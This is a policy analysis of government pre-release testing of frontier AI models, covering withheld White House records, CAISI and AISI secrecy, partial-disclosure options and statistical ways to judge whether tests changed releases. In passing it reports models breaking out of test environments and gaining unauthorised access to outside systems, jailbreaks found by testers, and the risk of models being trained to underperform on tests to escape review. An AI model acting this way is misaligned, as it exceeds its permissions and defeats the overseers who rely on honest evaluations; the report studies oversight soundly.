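The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, another White House office, answered for all four defendants and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. The government did have to supply an index that describes each record without revealing it, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised it:

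| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

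The national security ground applies only to properly classified information, which makes it hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. In August an unnamed White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, though not something officials would "broadcast" to everyone. The executive order classifies only the method for measuring models' hacking abilities. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the seven pages may include part of that method. But the government also decided that it could not release even a few harmless sentences. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

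The cybersecurity law is another surprising ground for withholding the framework. Congress passed the law in 2015 to encourage companies to share information about threats, and government rules for testing models are not obviously that kind of information.

According to the index, the 28 messages told AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The first was sent the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the last more than two months after that preview ended. In July a White House official denied that the government grants permission for releases. That may be true of public releases, but the messages are good evidence that officials approved early customers and continued to do so after GPT-5.6.

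### CAISI's link to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office, and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. There is no publicly known case of anyone altering or suppressing a finding for political reasons.

Outsiders would struggle to tell a softened finding from an honest one because CAISI has stopped publishing. When it published its methods along with its results, other experts could check whether the conclusions followed. They can't do that with a private briefing.

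The Associated Press did not name the office. If it is one of the offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the same people would be informally supervising the tests and deciding whether to ask for a delay that the results might justify. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy.

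A closer link between CAISI and the White House could also improve decisions. If CAISI's experts had been in regular contact with officials there in June, they might have told them how serious Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was before the government acted on it. This wouldn't require secrecy, since CAISI could brief the White House first and publish later.

### Reasons for secrecy

Governments and companies have four main reasons to keep test results private. A reason that justifies withholding a finding may not justify hiding that a test took place, or the criteria officials use to decide when a model is ready for release.

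| Reason | Does it cover the finding? | Does it cover the fact of testing? | Does it cover the criteria for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | The method, but rarely the conclusion | No | Only the test questions |
| Trade secrets | Where it reveals a product's design | Until the model is announced | No |
| Candour from developers | Partly | Hardly | No |
| National security | Sometimes, especially before public release | Rarely | Perhaps exact thresholds |

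Testers are right to withhold working jailbreaks and advice on growing pathogens, but they can still disclose that a jailbreak exists, since attackers can assume every model has one. Government test questions also need protection, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly to escape review. But keeping the framework from the public does little to prevent that, because officials have briefed the companies that might cheat.

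Trade secrets include how a company's safeguards work and which unreleased models it has. Some of CAISI's evaluations covered unreleased models, which the companies could reasonably expect it not to name. That reason no longer applies once the company announces the model. Customers' names are also business information, so the government has a fair argument for withholding parts of the 28 messages. The government did not claim this protection for the framework, which its own officials wrote.

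The argument from candour is that, because testing is voluntary, companies might give testers less access if every weakness became public. This is harder to test, because companies rarely disclose what they have held back. AISI's experience in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Its reports were often unflattering, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, but it did so because of incidents during testing, and there is no sign that it objected to AISI's reports.

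National security is the best reason to withhold findings from classified tests, such as how a model would attack a particular military network. It can also justify withholding findings about a model that only a few partners can use, because a hostile government can't easily test that model itself. That justification weakens once the model is public, because a hostile government can then use it too. CAISI's silence also protects less because AISI publishes detailed hacking results for leading American models, including the cost of a successful attack. Officials may want to keep the criteria secret so that rivals don't learn exactly which abilities worry them, but OpenAI publishes its own definition of Critical cyber capability with no obvious harm.

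### The case for disclosure

Critics of secrecy also want different things. Protect Democracy argued in its court filing that California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal framework, and that businesses were making irreversible commitments under rules they could not read. Both groups need the criteria, but not an account of how testers broke a particular model. The filing also mentions independent evaluators who study the same weaknesses. They would need more, including the test methods and at least some findings.

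Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. How the government handled Anthropic and OpenAI in June shows why this worry is reasonable. Officials treated Fable 5 more harshly than GPT-5.6, perhaps for good reasons, although GPT-5.6's jailbreaks were arguably worse. If officials had published their criteria, outsiders could have asked whether they applied the same standard to both companies. Publishing only the test results would have been less helpful, because readers would not have known which results were bad enough to stop a release.

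Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the testers are competent. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The agency is one of three in charge of setting up the classified testing process. The other two, the NSA and the Treasury, may make up for those losses, but outsiders cannot see the tests to assess them.

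Some of the criticism goes beyond the evidence. Allen wrote that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products". Officials have influenced when companies release models and who gets them first, but there is no public case of officials using the framework itself to forbid a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That is plausible after what happened to Fable 5, though the framework's text might show that a company can decline without penalty. If so, publishing it would help the administration's case.

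The Associated Press compared AI testing with government crash tests, whose results officials share with car buyers. The comparison supports publishing results that customers can use, but not every detail. Unlike crash-test data, a detailed report on a jailbreak could help someone misuse the product tested.

### Between full disclosure and none

Governments and developers already use several kinds of partial disclosure.

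| Form | Use so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at launch | AISI's own summary in Fable 5's system card | The developer decides whether to print it |
| Delayed report | AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks after release | The first customers have to decide without it |
| Results without names | AISI's tests of five models under colour names in 2024 | Customers can't tell which product is weak |
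| Sharing with chosen researchers | The executive order allows it, but there is no known case | The public has to trust the researchers |
| Closed briefing for legislators | No clear public case involving a CAISI evaluation | Legislators may be unable to repeat what they hear |
| Index of withheld records | The government's answer to Protect Democracy | Readers learn that records exist but not what the tests found |

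A summary at launch is probably the most useful of these for customers. AISI described its progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a few sentences, without giving attackers the method. CAISI could do the same even if its full reports remained classified. The legal publication Just Security pointed out that the executive order keeps the details of the benchmarking process secret but lets officials share the assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so officials could give outside experts some results without changing the order.

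Closed briefings are better suited to disputes about government decisions. In July Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department left Congress unsure when the government had done the evaluation behind the ban on Fable 5. In a closed session, members could have asked for the evaluation and checked its date. They could then have said publicly whether it predated the ban, without revealing anything about the model's abilities.

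The index from the lawsuit suggests another option, a public register of tests. Each entry could list the developer, the model, the test dates, the subjects tested and whether the testers reported a serious weakness. To protect trade secrets, the institute could leave out models until their launch. It could also wait to disclose a weakness until the developer had fixed it or a set period had passed. Readers could then see which models CAISI's 40 evaluations covered and which well-known models it had never tested. They could also see whether a test ended before the model's launch or, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, began after it.

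## Would the outcome have been different without the test?

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a test, and even a complete public register would record only what happened after each one. Most of the changes that followed government tests have at least one other plausible cause. For a few weeks in September and October 2026, AISI lost early access to some American models at the White House's request. This allowed a rare comparison with releases that AISI had not tested, but the period was too short to support many conclusions.

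### Rival explanations

The developer may already have known about the flaw, because companies attack their own safeguards before a launch. OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks finding weaknesses" before it previewed GPT-5.6, so it could already have found any flaw that AISI reported in those weeks.

Another tester may have found the same problem. For example, four private organisations were attacking GPT-5.6 before its public launch. This is less likely when the government's testers had better access than the others, as AISI did with GPT-5 in 2025.

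When a company acts after a government test, the pressure may have come from a competitor, a regulator or a public scandal. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. AISI published its report on the incident in its own tests five days later. Because a competitor's disclosure had already prompted Anthropic's investigation, the order of events alone doesn't show that AISI's report led to Anthropic's later rules for outside testers.

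After the same run of incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing "recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. This may be the closest any government finding has come to raising a developer's assessment of risk. AISI's report probably contributed to the change, since Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions it described. But Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents of its own, which might have been enough to raise the estimate without AISI's report.

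Finally, the company may have planned the change before the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September 2026, was the first of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with special safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains that the model's hacking abilities were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, a larger model, so the company gave it safeguards like those on its most capable models. If AISI had tested Sonnet 5.5 a week before its release, the new safeguards would have looked like a response to the test.

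Even if one of these explanations is true, a test can still matter because it can make a company act sooner. If a government report leads a company to fix a flaw in June that it would otherwise have fixed in August, users are protected two months earlier.

### How much two searches overlap

Suppose a company and a government institute search the same version of a model separately. The company finds 40 flaws and the institute finds 20, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The company has therefore found half of the institute's flaws. If those are a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, the company has found about half of the total, which must be about 80:

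40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain after two people inspect the same program. In this example, the two lists contain 50 different flaws, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. The institute's contribution is the 10 flaws that the company missed.

The company might have found some of those 10 later. If it searched again and found half the flaws it had missed, it would find about five of the 10. The institute's report would then have led the company to fix five flaws it would otherwise have missed, and to fix the other five sooner.

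The estimate of 80 depends on the two searches being independent and on every flaw being equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because in 2025 Anthropic gave government testers a record of known weaknesses, so the testers had reason to look elsewhere, which would reduce the overlap. The method also counts a minor flaw the same as a universal jailbreak.

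The formula fails if the company repairs the flaws it finds before the institute starts testing, as a careful company would. Suppose the model has 80 flaws and the company finds and repairs 40. The institute, which finds a quarter of the flaws present, finds 10 of the remaining 40. The formula divides by the number of flaws both found, which is zero. If the company had repaired only 36 of its 40, the institute would find about 11 of the remaining 44, including one the company already knew about. The formula would then give 40 × 11 ÷ 1 = 440 flaws instead of 80.

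Early repairs also increase the share of the institute's findings that are new to the company. When both searched the same version, that share was half. After the repairs, it is all or nearly all, although the institute has not become any better at finding flaws. A company may therefore be correct in saying that testers found flaws its own staff had missed, but this doesn't show how much the two searches would have overlapped without the repairs.

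### How likely it is that a test was decisive

Overlap concerns who found a flaw, but a company can know about a flaw and leave it alone. Call a test decisive if the company's decision to repair a flaw depends on the test. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance of this for a particular flaw. If the decision does depend on the test, there is a 90% chance that the company repairs the flaw after the report, since it might still run out of time. If the decision does not depend on the test, there is a 50% chance that the company repairs the flaw for its own reasons. The outsider then learns that the company repaired it. The chance that the test was decisive is now:

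(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.44

Out of 100 such flaws, the company would repair 27 because of the test and 35 for other reasons. The repair is evidence that the test had an influence, but other reasons are still the more likely explanation, since they account for 35 of the 62 repairs.

The result depends heavily on how likely the company was to make the change anyway, so an expensive or unwelcome change is better evidence of the test's influence than a routine repair. Most companies would want to repair a universal jailbreak once they knew about it. If the chance of a repair without the test is also 90%, the repair is equally likely whether or not the test was decisive, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 30%. But companies rarely want to postpone a launch. If the chance of a delay without the test is only 10%, seeing one raises the probability that the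 test was decisive to 79%.

### Preparation and clean results

Both calculations leave out what a company does because it expects a test. With the same 80-flaw model, the company might repair every flaw it finds before the institute tests it. The institute would then find a quarter of the remaining flaws, and the company would repair those too.

| How the company responds to the prospect of a test | Flaws it finds itself | Flaws the institute finds | Total repaired | Gain from testing |
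|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no government test | 40 | 0 | 40 | None |
| It searches as usual | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| It searches harder | 60 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| It searches less and relies on the institute | 28 | 13 | 41 | 1 |

The institute's report looks most impressive in the last case, where testing achieved almost nothing, and least impressive in the case where testing achieved the most. The number of flaws testers report is therefore a poor measure of their influence, even if the company fixes every one.

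Little public evidence shows which response is more common. OpenAI spent weeks preparing for GPT-5.6 knowing that government testers would examine the model, which fits the idea that companies search harder. But OpenAI also expected criminals and private testers to attack the model, and would have prepared for them anyway.

Researchers who study workplace safety inspections face a similar problem, because employers can fix hazards before an inspection they expect. The clearest answers come from places where an agency picks workplaces at random, so researchers can compare accident rates at inspected and uninspected workplaces. Even this comparison misses the effect of knowing that an inspector might come, which can improve safety in both groups. Random selection would be hard to use for AI models, because there are only a few leading models each year and governments most want to test the most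 dangerous ones.

A test that finds no serious problem can also affect a release without outsiders being able to tell, as in the invented case of the company that avoided a four-week delay. CAISI's largely reassuring biology results for GPT-5.5 might have settled a real doubt at OpenAI or only confirmed what its staff already thought, and the launch would have looked the same either way.

### Selective publication

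Companies, governments and critics all choose which cases to publicise. In the example of 100 flaws, the company repairs 62 and leaves 38, and the tests are decisive in 27 cases. If the company writes only about the 62 repairs, readers may conclude that every government finding leads to a change and that the tests caused all the repairs. To correct these mistakes, readers would need to know about the 38 unrepaired flaws and the company's own reasons for acting.

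AISI has a growing incentive to show its influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI can no longer take early access to new models for granted. They call it highly effective and, citing a government department's annual report, credit it with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-deployment tests. That figure is the government's own and doesn't measure whether products improved as a result.

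Companies gain from appearing responsive to testers and from blaming the government for unpopular decisions. OpenAI's statement that it limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request was probably accurate, but it also directed customers' frustration at the government.

American officials cited a government evaluation in support of the ban on Claude Fable 5 but denied controlling the release of GPT-5.6. The citation made the ban look better founded, while admitting control would have been hard to reconcile with the president's executive order. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was "dictating" which companies could use new models. Critics who fear a hidden licensing system also have reason to emphasise the government's influence.

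### When AISI lost early access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June, Axios had named that office as one of two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before letting partners have the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report.

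The administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) also relies on the Telegraph and attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's 17-day gap is the time between the two press reports, not between the decisions.

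The gap was longer for Anthropic, which released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal, without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described this as the first time AISI had not evaluated an Anthropic model before its release. Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro, but Butcher attributes it to the White House.

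Two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand. If the policy was to hold every new model back from AISI, then either American testers finished with Astra early or officials made an exception.

| Release date in 2026 | Model or product | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved American organisations | Reportedly not |
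| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly not |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Unclear |
| 29 September | Dots, agents that run on Astra | Unclear, though AISI had tested Astra itself |

Only Sonnet 5.5 and dots were released within the 17 days, and dots was not a new model. The three models released on 22 September came out two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, still linked them to the request and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote.

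### Whether the untested releases were different

The best available comparison is between Claude Opus 5, released in July, and Opus 5.5. In the summary of Opus 5's system card, Anthropic lists AISI's cyber range tests among its evidence about hacking. In the same part of the Opus 5.5 summary, it cites only its own tests. Readers of the summaries therefore had less evidence from outside the company about the newer model, which was at least as good at hacking in every test Anthropic reported.

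The safeguards did not become weaker when AISI's tests stopped. Opus 5.5 got the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and the same rules for cyber requests as Opus 5. Anthropic also set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which blocks more harmless requests, and attributed it to the model's greater capabilities. A more capable model would need stricter safeguards whether or not AISI had tested it, so the added caution doesn't show how the end of testing affected Anthropic's decisions.

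Other testers did not clearly substitute for government testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two private testers, Frontier Design and METR, and no government body. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and examined whether it could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

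The gap shows that companies can release major models without AISI's tests. This caused concern in Britain that reviews of leading models would become the "sole province of Washington" (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The gap is weak evidence about what AISI's tests would have changed, partly because there were so few releases. If the tests normally led to an important change in one model out of five, there would still be a 33% chance that none of five untested models needed such a change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Outsiders might also fail to notice a missing change, because a model with an undiscovered flaw looks the same at launch as one without it.

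Anthropic also carried its policy on cyber requests over from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so anything it had learned from AISI's earlier tests could still protect the new model. The companies had no reason to think the gap would be permanent, so they still had to prepare for AISI's next tests. They also faced other government testing, because the White House wanted American officials to examine the models first. The comparison therefore shows, at most, what AISI adds to CAISI's tests, and CAISI's results for these models are not public.

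AISI was able to ask for early access again after 17 days, and by November it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. A gap in early access of a year or two would be more informative, especially if AISI tested the same models after their release. If it found many serious flaws that the companies had missed, its usual pre-release tests would probably have made a difference.

### Three earlier cases

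Among the repairs made in 2025, CAISI's influence is clearest in the fix for ChatGPT Agent's security flaws. Other explanations don't easily account for how quickly the flaws were fixed, though the test may have changed only when that happened. The testers' influence on Anthropic's restructured classifiers is less clear, because the company was already considering similar improvements. The testers probably made the redesign happen sooner or go further.

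The tests before Claude Fable 5's launch probably made no difference to the government's order, since AISI's partial jailbreak had been public for three days without prompting an order. CAISI's later test is more likely to have made a difference, because the ban might have lasted longer without it.

Delaying GPT-5.6 was bad for OpenAI, which suggests outside influence, though more from the government's wish to test the model than from what it found. OpenAI's own search or the four private testers could plausibly have led to the repairs made before the public launch even without AISI's test, and no public record shows how far their findings overlapped with AISI's.

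AISI's decision to stop its own tests in July 2026 is easier to explain than any of these, because AISI both discovered the incident and made the decision.

### Records that would settle the question

Most of the missing evidence probably exists, or would be cheap to create.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The institute's findings, with dates and model versions | Whether a finding arrived before the decision |
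| The company's log of flaws, with the date and source of each first report | Whether the company or another tester already knew |
| The launch date and repairs that the company had planned before the test | Whether the change was coming anyway |
| A decision log with the options that executives considered and their reasons | Whether a clean result prevented a delay, and whether political pressure mattered |
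| A complete list of tests, including those that led to no change | How often tests matter |

The plan made before the test is probably the most valuable of these, because its writers could not have adapted it to the results. A company could give a copy to an independent auditor, who would later compare it with what happened. For example, if the plan already included a two-week preview, holding one after a government test would be weak evidence that the test influenced the release.

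A plan could not show everything that expecting a test had already led a company to do. Drafts written before the company knew a government would examine the model would help, but few probably exist now that companies routinely expect such tests. Researchers could also estimate this effect by comparing how hard a company searches for flaws in models that governments will test and in similar models that they won't.

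Auditors could also make the overlap method work. The company and the institute would each give the auditor a list of the flaws it had found before seeing the other's list. The company would also keep a copy of the model and its safeguards from before it made any repairs, and the institute would run some of its tests on that copy. Testers rarely have time for this before a launch, but they could do it afterwards without delaying the release.
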